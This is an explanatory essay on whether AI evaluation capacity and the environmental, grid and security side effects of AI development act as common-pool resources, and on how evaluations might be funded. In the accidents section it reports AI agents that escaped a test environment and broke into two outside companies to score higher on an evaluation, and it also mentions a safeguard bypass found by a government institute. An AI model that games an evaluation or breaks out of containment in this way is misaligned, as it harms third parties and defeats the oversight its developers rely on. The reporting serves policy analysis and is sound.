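Permission to use a model isn't rival either. A developer can give a second evaluator access without taking any from the first. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for a single study. Most evaluators get much less access. Brundage and colleagues found that they can usually only send questions to a model and read its answers, and can't see its inner workings or training records.

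Questions to a model can be rival, since one tester's use can leave fewer for the others. Axios reports that testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. Suppose the cap is 30,000 questions a day and four testers want 10,000 each. If one tester sends 24,000 in the morning, the other three have to share 6,000. No tester can stop the others from using up the cap, so among the testers the connection works like a small common-pool resource. But the developer could prevent this by giving each tester a separate allowance or by raising the cap.

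Developers can also accidentally waste staff-weeks of evaluators' work. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that updated a model during a test, invalidating the earlier results, or switched to a weaker version without warning when their servers were busy.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this causes the short testing periods and limited access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about losing access to the next model, which would prevent it from evaluating that model. In theory it could refuse to test the company's products, but this would usually have little effect on the release, since no law requires a test beforehand.

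### Are secure facilities shared resources?

Evaluators need good security because they hold passwords, unreleased test questions and sometimes a developer's secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March, although the key worked only for models that were already public. Attackers later probed its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes attackers didn't reach sensitive information in either incident.

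A secure facility can be a locked room or an isolated computer system. Its owner can use it for one test after another, and perhaps for several at once, so it is a club good until it's full. Even before then, a new client can make it less attractive to existing ones, which is a kind of crowding that more floor space won't fix. Brundage and colleagues note that companies may worry about secrets passing between them when they share an auditor.

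The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes a system that could reduce this worry. Ideally, the evaluator couldn't access the model's weights, and the developer couldn't find out which tests the evaluator ran. Such systems are known to be possible, but companies and evaluators use much less than the technology allows. Someone still has to do the engineering and decide how much access each kind of test needs.

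The rooms, servers and security staff for such a system are rival, but a published design for it is a public good, so each evaluator has a reason to wait for another to pay for the design. MINT Lab's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports a related complaint from Carly Tryens that rules on AI audits require security and privacy but provide little guidance on how to achieve them.

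### Could developers overuse a free public institute?

The best case for calling evaluation capacity a common-pool resource would be a public institute required to test, for free, every model developers submit. Its staff time would still be rival, but it could no longer refuse anyone.

Suppose an institute that evaluates AI models has 12 staff-weeks and divides them equally among all submissions. With three submissions, each gets four staff-weeks, two for setting up the test and two for looking for flaws. If one developer also submits a slightly different version of its model, each of the four submissions gets three staff-weeks, which leaves only one for looking for flaws. The developer with two submissions still gets two staff-weeks of this work in total, and it receives two reports instead of one. The other two developers get half as much as before. The total time spent looking for flaws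 falls from six staff-weeks to four, because the institute has to set up an extra test.

Much like a herder on Hardin's pasture, the developer gets all the benefit of its extra submission and bears only part of the loss. The loss is also a true externality, because nobody gains the two staff-weeks that the extra set-up uses.

Rushed releases can cause similar harm. If one developer gives the institute two months' notice and another gives ten days, the institute will be tempted to move staff to the second model, because it will soon be on sale whether or not anyone has tested it. The first developer then waits longer or gets a less thorough test, so developers would learn that early notice doesn't benefit them.

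However, the comparison with the pasture has an important weakness, because herders want grass but developers don't always want to be tested. Testing can reassure customers, but a bad result can delay a release and embarrass the company. If testing is voluntary, a free institute may get too few submissions from the developers it most needs to examine, and could miss a dangerous model even while it is overloaded with harmless ones.

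New laws may increase demand for evaluators without creating this kind of institute. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab. These audits differ from model testing but need some of the same experts. Since each developer must hire its own auditor, an auditor with too many clients can raise its fee or decline the work.

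In Europe, a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI asks signatories to use independent evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues point out that this applies only if the developer can find qualified ones. A shortage of evaluators could therefore reduce the number of tests, because a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without a test.

### Refusing clients, charging fees and bidding for experts

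The main objection to the common-pool view is that evaluators can already limit demand by turning down work, whereas a common-pool resource has no owner who can make such choices. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators choose projects partly by how risky a system is and how much they expect to learn from testing it. Evaluators couldn't provide the most demanding kind of audit to every frontier developer, but they could probably provide simpler audits to most of them.

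Evaluators can also charge, although some prefer not to. METR's *Featured Research* page says the organization doesn't accept payment for assessing the risks of AI models. It relies on donations instead, though companies do give it free access to their models. A developer can't get evaluated sooner by offering METR more money. METR's staff time is still a private good, just as a free meal at a soup kitchen is, because METR can decide who gets it.

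Evaluators compete with AI companies for experts through pay. METR, for example, advertises salaries "competitive with top AI labs". If an AI company outbids an evaluator for an expert, the harm to the evaluator is only a pecuniary externality, meaning one that works through prices, and is not a sign that anyone is overusing a shared resource.

But this argument doesn't show that enough experts will test models. Suppose an expert could earn $600,000 at an AI company, where her work would be worth $700,000. An evaluator could pay her $400,000, and her reports there would be worth $1 million to the public. She would do more good at the evaluator, but it can't easily outbid the company because the people who benefit from its published reports don't pay for them. Too few experts work on evaluation in this example because its results are public goods. Limiting how many companies may use each evaluator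 wouldn't raise the evaluator's offer.

Evaluators may also train too few people, because developers can hire the people they train. If an evaluator spends a year teaching someone to test models and a developer then hires that person, the developer benefits from training it didn't pay for, unless the evaluator paid the trainee less during that year. A grant for training would help with this even if no evaluator had a queue.

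### What do queues, refusals and shortened tests show?

Records of how evaluators use their time could help answer the question. If a public institute has to accept every request and its waiting list keeps growing, it is probably being overused. If evaluators often refuse work or raise their fees, their time is scarce but excludable. If tests end early while the evaluators are still free to continue, the developer's timetable is limiting the testing.

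In the clearest documented case, the developer appears to have limited the time for testing. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to test the Astra model before its release. It got four, according to NPR, and had already reduced the scope of its assessment. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent test often needs at least 20 working days, so even the agreed period was short. Nothing in NPR's account suggests that another client's project caused the cut.

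Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes an incomplete test by the UK AI Security Institute. In six hours, the institute's experts found a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards. The order of events therefore matters as well as the total time, because even a long test can't check a repair that the developer finishes on the last day. It is unclear from the article whether the institute lacked time, access or staff, so it is weaker evidence than SecureBio's about which resource ran out.

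Other testers told Axios that they now sometimes get days instead of weeks for testing. This complaint fits SecureBio's published figures, although evaluators have an incentive to blame developers rather than their own planning.

There is less evidence about refusals and queues. According to Hugging Face, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has stopped adding new models while it works on making its results more reliable. This shows how easily an evaluator can exclude everyone from even a popular service, but not how many developers would otherwise have asked for a test.

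Brundage and colleagues propose public reports at least every three months on the total capacity for AI audits and its growth rate. Evaluators could add how many requests they received and refused, how long each accepted developer waited, and why any test ended early. A public institute could also record how often it moved staff from one model to another. If careful tests regularly lost staff to rushed ones, the institute would need the right to require notice from developers. If its staff were regularly ready before developers gave them access, hiring more would achieve little.

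## Is the capacity to absorb the side effects of training runs a common-pool resource?

Nobody can refuse carbon dioxide entry to the atmosphere the way an evaluator can turn down a client. The atmosphere is a sink, a resource that people use by putting something into it. Fishers deplete a fishery by taking fish out, whereas users of a sink deplete its capacity to absorb more. Economists can apply the same two tests to this absorptive capacity, asking whether one user's waste leaves less room for others and whether anyone can keep a user out.

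### Five developers on one lake

Imagine five AI developers that cool their data centres with water from the same lake. Each unit of computing activity warms the lake a little, which makes cooling more expensive for all five. If X is their total activity, each unit earns its owner, in millions of dollars,

return per unit = 12 − X

When four of the developers run two units each, the fifth earns 3 from running one unit, 4 from two and 3 from three, so it also runs two. All five are in the same position, so they run 10 units in total, each unit returns 2, and together they earn 20. They would earn the most, 36, if they ran only 6 units in total. They overshoot for the same reason as Hardin's herders. More developers make this worse: 11 developers would run 11 units in total and together earn only 11.

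People who own no data centre may also depend on the lake. If warmer water kills fish and costs local fishers 4 for every unit of activity, the figures become:

| Total activity | Developers' gain | Fishers' loss | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (each developer acts alone) | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 6 (best for the developers) | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 (best for everyone) | 32 | 16 | 16 |

Cutting activity from 10 units to 6 helps both groups, so the developers have reason to agree on it. Cutting it further, from 6 to 4, would save the fishers 8 but cost the developers 4. Even a perfect agreement among developers would therefore leave activity too high. The fishers could pay the developers between 4 and 8 to make the last cut, but each fisher would prefer the others to pay.

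The model leaves out benefits to outsiders. If each unit also produced research worth 4 to other people, that benefit would cancel the harm, and 6 units would be best for everyone combined. But the people who gain from the research may live far from the lake, and the calculation includes no compensation for the fishers.

### How much of the load comes from training?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. It expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Consumption by data centres that focus on AI rose by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. In the full report, IEA (2026), the agency warns that data on the sector are still patchy.

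Training accounts for only part of this. Data centres also store files and stream video, and much of their AI work is inference, which means running models that are already trained. A newsletter article, *The IEA Weighs in*, quotes the agency as saying that AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference". Epoch AI says the leading laboratories don't use much of the world's AI compute, so even the total for AI-focused data centres is a poor measure of frontier training.

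A single training run can still be large. Epoch AI estimates that training the final version of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and abandoned models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that final runs made up less than 25% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If xAI divided its spending in a similar way, and its energy use was proportional to spending, developing Grok 4 took as much energy as more than 16,000 Americans use in a year.

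Training uses far less than the full 485 TWh, but counting only final runs leaves out most of what it takes to develop a model. The distinction between training and other uses matters less for the sinks, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever job produced it. A limit on training runs alone would therefore miss most of the load on them.

The difference is more useful when a developer chooses a site. The newsletter article points out that data centres tend to cluster near cities and fibre networks, and suggests that inference will reinforce this. A training run has no customers waiting for replies, so a developer can more easily put it where the grid and water supply have spare capacity, or pause it for an hour when electricity is short.

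### The atmosphere

The atmosphere best fits the definition of a common-pool resource. Under any limit on warming, a tonne of carbon dioxide from one power plant leaves less room for emissions from every other plant, so the room is rival. No government can stop plants in other countries from using it.

Data centres are fairly small users of this pool. The IEA expects the emissions associated with them to double to around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, or about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. The five developers on the lake could restore it by themselves, but even if AI companies stopped all their emissions, about 98% of the power sector's would remain. AI companies also have less reason to act, because nearly all the harm from their carbon dioxide falls on other people, while a developer on the lake pays for some of the warming through its own cooling bill.

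A government can keep power plants on its territory from polluting by refusing them permits. This works well against soot, which mostly harms people near the chimney, because the regulator who can refuse the permit also protects those people. It works badly against carbon dioxide, which mixes into the whole planet's air. A state can therefore close the local sink that a gas turbine uses, but not the global one.

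### Water

Many data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water, which is then no longer available to nearby towns. Water is therefore rival wherever it is scarce. Local rules determine how hard it is to exclude users, so the type of good can change within a few miles, across a city boundary. A city that supplies water through metered pipes can refuse a data centre or cap its use, which makes the water a private good. If the law lets any landowner drill a well, as in the Californian basin that Elinor Ostrom studied, the neighbours have little power to stop a data centre from pumping, which makes the water a common-pool resource.

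Water shortages can also develop at different speeds. Suppose an aquifer refills by 100 million litres a year and holds a usable reserve of 200 million. Farms take 80 million litres a year, and a new data centre takes another 40 million. Total use now exceeds the refill by 20 million litres a year, so the reserve lasts ten years, and perhaps no well runs dry in the first nine. A city's pipes, however, can fail on a single hot afternoon when everyone needs water at once. Regulators therefore need figures for both annual and peak use, and Texas asked data centres for both in 2026.

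Saving water can also shift the load to a different sink. A data centre that cools its chips with air needs much less water but usually more electricity. If that electricity comes from a gas plant, the data centre takes less water from the river but causes more emissions into the atmosphere. This trade can be worthwhile in a desert but not beside a large river, which is a reason to leave water rules to local regulators.

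### The grid and the Texas pause

Grid capacity is rival because the power one customer uses at the busiest hour isn't available to others. It is also excludable, since a grid operator can refuse to connect a new customer. That makes it a private good, although Garrido-Merchán counts energy among his AI commons.

A grid operator can refuse new demand quickly, as happened in Texas in 2026. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to audit every data centre that wanted a connection (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Projects that did not comply would not be connected. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT responded the same day. It stopped approving the start-up of data centres and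 cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more and postponed the first group study of large new customers.

The governor's office gave the size of the queue as a reason. Customers had asked for more than 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. Casper (2026) reported in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* that the highest demand ever recorded on the ERCOT grid was 91 gigawatts, on 22 July. If data centres continuously drew the 427 gigawatts requested for them, they would use about 3,700 TWh a year, nearly four times what the IEA expects all data centres worldwide to use in 2030.

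Most of those projects will therefore never be built in Texas. The chair of the utility regulator, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects from its group study. They made up about three-fifths of the gigawatts it had sorted. It provisionally put 204 projects in the top tier, but even these add up to 66.4 gigawatts, almost three-quarters of the record peak.

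Developers had overused the queue rather than the grid. A place in line can be valuable, so a company has a reason to apply in several places and build in one. Each speculative application takes engineers' time and makes it harder for everyone else to predict where the grid will need new lines. Under the regulator's draft rules, a project that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of what remained of its deposit, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). If $10 million remained, the project would lose $8 million. That should discourage frivolous applications, but it also gives companies already in the queue a reason to stay there. According to the article, the regulator was expected to consider larger refunds.

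The threat of refusal also produced information. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that only 28 of 377 data centre firms answered when the regulator had earlier asked about their water and power use. When developers risked being refused a connection, they responded for 95% of the projects in the audit, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), published on 3 December. The two groups were not identical, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. ERCOT also asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and six agreed. This is another provision problem, because most of the benefit of publishing would go to others.

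The pause didn't cover data centres that generate all their own power, which don't need ERCOT, or those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It calculates that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to be reliable without the grid. If a state closes the grid it controls, it can therefore push developers to burn gas on site and emit more into the atmosphere, which it doesn't control.

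Abbott tried to close part of this gap on 21 September by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. In October two advocacy groups noticed that some construction permits were still going through. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the agency then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper. Refusing permits takes staff time even when a regulator has full legal power to refuse them.

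The agency began issuing permits again in mid-November, but the grid pause was a separate order, and National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that anyone had lifted it. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on data centres. ERCOT planned to finish its audit by 10 December. Refusing a connection is much easier than taking one away. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she doubted she could stop projects that already had approval, and that a majority of state senators had backed a bill with rules on cooling, water reporting and the grid.

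### Who pays for a new power line?

A higher electricity price by itself is a pecuniary externality, because the extra money customers pay goes to generators. Prices may not rise at all. The IEA notes that steady new demand can lower them where plants and lines have spare capacity, by spreading fixed costs over more sales.

Grid upgrades are different. Suppose a utility builds a $100 million line for a data centre and divides the bill among a million households. Each pays $100 for steel and labour used to serve somebody else. If the data centre then uses half the power it asked for, or never opens, the households still have to pay. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that Abbott had told regulators earlier in the summer to make data centres cover such costs. In November the regulator's staff proposed a standard contract under which the customer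 would pay the full cost of its connection and a minimum bill based on the power it had reserved, and ERCOT could in some circumstances give unused capacity to someone else.

Customers connected to the grid also share its stability. The IEA says that server demand in an AI data centre can swing by more than 50% of capacity within a second. In a one-gigawatt data centre, that is more than 500 megawatts, and the disturbance can reach other customers. The grid operator can manage this as a club would, by requiring batteries as a condition of connection.

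### Accidents and the time of defenders

Some side effects fall on other people's computer systems. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The accident therefore happened during testing, not during a training run or customers' use of a model. The direct cause was that the test environment failed to contain the agents, which a cap on training runs would not have addressed.

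In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. The skill came from training, and Anthropic must have discovered it before any public use, presumably by testing the model. Even a flaw that nobody has exploited takes up programmers' time, because they have to repair it before an attacker finds it. According to Axios, the disclosure also pushed the American government into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, which takes officials' time.

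The security staff's time is probably not a shared sink for the two companies. A day that Hugging Face's staff spend on a break-in is lost to Hugging Face, but it takes nothing from Modal Labs' staff. Both companies suffered a true externality, but each loss was private. Each company also had the right to keep the agents out, and a break-in did not make its staff's time a commons.

The time of the volunteers and small teams who maintain free software is a better candidate. They have to accept reports of flaws from anyone, because they can't tell which reports are serious until they have read them. Suppose a maintainer has time for 20 reports a week and used to receive 15, three of them serious. Several companies then use their models to look for flaws in her code, and she receives 60 reports a week, six of them serious. If she reads them in random order, she will reach only two of the serious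 ones on average, down from three. Her time is rival and she can't easily refuse anyone, so for the companies it works like a common-pool resource.

Government responders, such as national cyber agencies, can likewise decide which attack to deal with first, but they can't choose whether attacks happen. Axios's account doesn't show that either kind of defender was overloaded. Evidence of overload would be a growing backlog of unrepaired flaws, or an agency that left one incident alone because it was busy with another.

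Defenders also have new hours to work with each week, so the pace of new problems matters more than their total. Maintainers who can repair 20 flaws a month would keep up if models found 15 a month, but their backlog would grow by 10 a month if models found 30. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related point after the break-ins when he said developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden".

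### Can a risk of catastrophe be rationed?

A catastrophe that struck everyone would be a public bad, the harmful counterpart of a public good. Nobody could opt out, and the harm would be non-rival because harm to one person would not reduce the harm to others. A risky training run therefore uses nothing up unless people set a limit on the total risk they will accept.

Such a limit would make risk rival. If each run independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is

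1 − 0.99ⁿ

The total risk is about 4.9% for five runs and 9.6% for ten. If governments agreed to accept a total risk of 5%, five runs would stay within the limit. A sixth would raise the risk to 5.9%, so the developer that did the fifth run would leave no room for anyone else's.

The atmosphere's room for carbon dioxide likewise depends on how much warming people accept. Engineers can measure a plant's emissions, but nobody can yet measure how much of a risk budget a training run would use. The table shows how much depends on that figure.

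| Chance of catastrophe per run | Runs that fit in a 5% budget | Chance that ten runs cause no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 | 99% |
| 1% | 5 | 90% |
| 5% | 1 | 60% |

As the right-hand column shows, ten runs without a catastrophe would be unsurprising in any of the three cases, so experience would be slow to settle the matter. Ruling out a 1% risk per run with the usual 95% confidence would take about 300 such runs, and by then the models would be so different that the early runs would be little evidence about the next one.

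Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, contrast AI with aviation, where a long record of flights and known kinds of failure allows precise risk estimates. They argue that advanced AI systems are too new and opaque for this, and that tests for dangerous abilities miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of. The assumption that runs fail independently is also doubtful. If all developers relied on the same faulty safety method, ten runs might fail together or not at all, and the total risk could be nearer 1% than 9.6%. Some of the danger also comes from what people later do with a model, which a budget for training runs would not cover.

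If a regulator counted each run against the budget according to its estimated risk, developers would have a reason to distort the estimates. A developer that got its estimate down from 1% to 0.5% would use up half as much of the budget. Better safeguards would lower the estimate, but hiring a more optimistic consultant might lower it too.

Risk is hard to estimate and compute is much easier to count, so Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit compute instead. The group, which includes a member of the campaign organisation PauseAI, wants governments to be able to block any training run above a set number of operations. Regulatory proposals often use 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for closer scrutiny. A ceiling on each run doesn't create a shared budget, because any number of developers could train models just below it. A quota on chip production, which the group also discusses, would limit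 total compute.

A fixed ceiling also weakens as developers learn to do more with less compute. If efficiency doubled every year, a run at the ceiling three years from now would achieve what takes eight times as much compute today. The group suggests that experts regularly revise the ceiling based on tests of what models can do. A harder problem is that the ceiling gives developers no reason to take more care, because careful and reckless developers who use the same compute count equally against it.

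### Taxes, tradable limits and liability

Three standard remedies give different results on the lake. A tax charges developers for each unit of activity. A tradable limit fixes the total and lets developers buy and sell shares of it. Liability makes them compensate people they harm.

| Remedy | Total activity | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −20 |
| Liability to the fishers | 6.7 | 8.9 |
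| Tax of 7.2 per unit | 4 | 16 |
| Tradable limit of 4 units | 4 | 16 |

The tax covers two losses. When total activity is 4 units, an extra unit costs the fishers 4 and, by warming the lake, costs the other four developers 3.2. Liability to the fishers covers only the first loss, so developers still don't pay for the losses they cause each other. If they were liable to the fishers and also agreed to maximize their combined earnings, they would choose 4 units.

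The tax collects 28.8 of the 32 that the developers earn at that level, which leaves them with 3.2. They had 20 with no rules, so they will probably resist unless the government returns some of the money. If the government instead gives them permits for the 4 units for free, they keep all 32 and the fishers still lose 16. Activity reaches the right level in both cases, but the government has to decide separately who gets the value of the lake.

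Trading lowers the total cost of cutting activity when developers' costs differ. Suppose the government needs to remove two units of activity. One developer could move work to another site for $1 million a unit, while a second would lose $5 million for each unit it cut. If each cuts one, the total cost is $6 million. If the second pays the first to cut both, the total cost is $2 million. A tax would have the same effect, because only the first developer would find it cheaper to move than to pay.

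Taxes and limits both work well for carbon dioxide, since it doesn't matter where a tonne comes from. But there is little reason to have a special carbon tax or limit for AI. If a data centre's power plant is already under a strict limit on the whole sector's emissions, its owner has to buy permits from other emitters, and total emissions stay the same. Trading is riskier for water. Moving a permit from a wet county to a dry one keeps the state's total unchanged but may empty the dry county's wells.

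Taxes and limits also fail in different ways when a government sets them at the wrong level. A carbon tax that is slightly too low causes slightly more warming, but a charge for power that is slightly too low at the busiest hour can cause a blackout, so grid operators also need a hard limit. The limit doesn't have to apply all year. The IEA suggests that operators offer faster connections to data centres that agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power, and a training run might suit such a contract well.

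Liability is the best fit for accidents like the break-ins, where both the developer and the victim can be identified. It also rewards precautions that a regulator can't see. Suppose that better isolation for a developer's tests would cost $1 million and reduce the chance of a $50 million accident from 4% to 1%. This would reduce the expected damage by $1.5 million, so a developer that has to pay for the damage will buy the isolation, but a developer that doesn't have to pay may not. However, the victim has to prove whose agents broke in, and a volunteer who loses a week to bug reports is unlikely to sue.

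Liability is a much weaker deterrent to carelessness when the harm could be catastrophic. A run with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has an expected harm of $10 billion. A company worth $100 billion can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, and it has too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance, a tax on risk and a market in risk permits would all need estimates of the risk, which are missing. Governments can still require a licence for the largest runs and make it conditional on precautions that are worth taking whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%, such as keeping test systems off the open internet.

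## Who should pay for evaluations and decide which models are tested?

Readers can use a published evaluation without paying for it, so someone else usually has to fund it. Whoever pays may also influence which models evaluators test and how thoroughly. A good arrangement therefore has to overcome free-riding, keep evaluators independent of the companies they test, and ration their limited time. Four arrangements do this to different degrees.

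| | Does it overcome free-riding? | Are evaluators independent? | Who rations their time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax-funded institute** | Yes, within one country | Of developers, but not of politicians | Officials |
| **Pooled fund** | Only if payment is compulsory | Mostly, if developers can't choose the evaluator | The fund's managers |
| **Developers hire auditors** | Only if the law requires audits | Not very | Developers and auditors, through fees |
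| **International consortium** | Only if enough members pay | Depends on how much power developers have in it | A joint body |

### Tax-funded institutes

Governments usually pay for undersupplied public goods from taxes, because taxpayers can't leave the bill to others. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Congress give CAISI, the US government's evaluator, at least $84 million a year, or about 25 cents per American. The British institute already receives a budget of roughly that size.

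The think tank argues that developers may soon automate much of their own research, and that the government is poorly equipped to measure how fast this is happening. It also wants CAISI to advise senior officials directly, write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, and help industry develop ways to verify what AI companies are doing. Testing would compete with these jobs for staff, so $84 million would pay for fewer evaluations than if it were all spent on testing.

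An institute that doesn't need clients can publish a harsh report without losing income, and it can test the riskiest models first, whoever made them. But however well funded it is, it can get access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees or the law requires it.

Politicians can also put pressure on an institute they fund. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and is unwilling to slow the industry's growth. A government with that view could cut the institute's budget after an embarrassing report. Even a supportive legislature may set the budget a year before anyone knows how many models will need testing. Legislators can reduce both problems by funding the institute for several years at a time and requiring it by law to publish its findings, though a later legislature could undo either. A second evaluator with a different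 source of funding gives some further protection, because a politician who wanted to suppress a finding would have to stop both from publishing it.

Governments can pay for evaluations without designing them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four options for who develops them: government staff, government working with contractors, outside organisations funded by grants, and AI companies themselves. It proposes nine criteria, applied in two steps, for finding organisations that are both capable of developing a particular evaluation and suitable to do so.

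The organisation most able to run an evaluation may not be the most suitable one. Testing whether a model knows secret details of nuclear weapons requires people with security clearance, so a government laboratory may be the only organisation able to do it. A developer's own engineers probably know most about the system that monitors its agents, but they have a conflict of interest in testing it. In that case, government could give an outside group a grant and require the developer to explain the system to that group. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that somebody broker such relationships between evaluators and companies.

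### A fund that developers pay into

After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association was the beginning of TÜV, which now inspects products from cars to medical devices. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) want AI developers to do something similar before a disaster happens.

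Under one proposal, developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. A developer could not replace an evaluator whose report it disliked. The proposal cites the case of Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

Under one proposal, each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI to an evaluation fund. The proposal estimates this at $10 million to $50 million per company and compares it to the audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and set minimum standards for evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial money.

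Fees are only one source of bias. Koivula and Tlaie point out that an evaluator's staff may own shares in a company they used to work for, or hope to work for the company they are testing. They propose rotating evaluators after a set period, as the UK requires for the auditors of listed companies, and creating a protected channel for reporting interference.

The fund's weakness is that developers could threaten to leave it. If five developers pay $20 million each and one withdraws after a bad report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, and its managers may be more cautious next time. The company that left can still use the general findings and test methods the fund publishes. Requiring contributions by law would solve this, but would make them a special tax on AI developers. This would still have advantages over ordinary taxation, since the companies whose products create the need for testing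 would pay, and legislators would not have to find the money every year.

### How to divide a $100 million bill

Suppose three developers have to raise $100 million a year between them (all figures here are invented). Alder is an established company, Birch sells a lot but trains fairly small models, and Cedar is a newcomer that trains large models and has few customers.

| | Revenue | Training compute | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by compute |
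|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder** | $60 billion | 40 units | $33.3 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| **Birch** | $35 billion | 20 units | $33.3 million | $35 million | $20 million |
| **Cedar** | $5 billion | 40 units | $33.3 million | $5 million | $40 million |

Equal shares need no measurement, but they take a larger percentage of revenue from smaller companies. Cedar would pay 0.67% of its revenue and Alder 0.06%. Equal shares also give companies a financial reason to merge. If Birch and Cedar became one company, their combined bill would fall from $66.7 million to $50 million, and Alder's would rise to $50 million.

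Dividing the cost in proportion to revenue reflects developers' ability to pay. But Cedar would pay a twelfth as much as Alder, although it trains just as much and its models may need as much testing. Developers would also have a reason to book their AI revenue elsewhere. A company that sells a chatbot together with office software could claim that customers were mostly paying for the software.

Dividing the levy by compute matches the need for testing more closely and also gives developers an incentive, though a tiny one, to train with less. If a unit of compute costs $50 million, ten more units would cost Cedar $500 million and raise its share of the levy by $5.5 million, or about 1% of the extra spending. Relabelling ten units of training as other computing would cost Cedar almost nothing and save it $6.7 million, so the fund would need to check developers' records. Because the total is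 fixed, Alder and Birch would pay whatever Cedar avoided, which gives them a reason to support the checks.

For a fund that tests frontier models, compute is probably the best basis of the three. Capital expenditure, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest, is a rougher measure of the same thing. It misses developers that rent their chips, because the chips count as the cloud company's spending. But charging a fixed percentage of it lets the fund grow with the industry without a new negotiation each year. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05%, developers would need a combined capital expenditure of $200 billion to raise $100 million.

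### Developers that hire their own auditors

An audit can also be a private service that a developer buys, as companies buy audits of their accounts. Several laws and proposals in the United States take this approach:

- Illinois's SB 315 contains the audit duty for large developers that starts in 2028.
- California's SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private groups that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026.
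- The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would use such organisations nationally.
- The White House accord of September 2026 encourages AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary.

According to CNBC, the policy non-profit Fathom proposed independent verification organisations in 2025 and helped draft the federal bill. In Fathom's version, the government would license these organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the California bills, though OpenAI says it would prefer a federal requirement.

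A legal duty to buy an audit stops a developer from leaving the cost of testing its own models to others, whereas a company can ignore a voluntary accord and save the money. Neither provides money for research into better tests, which every auditor could use.

Fees ration auditors' time, and high fees can attract new firms. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding in August. But a university that releases a powerful open-weight model may not be able to afford an audit, even if its model most needs testing.

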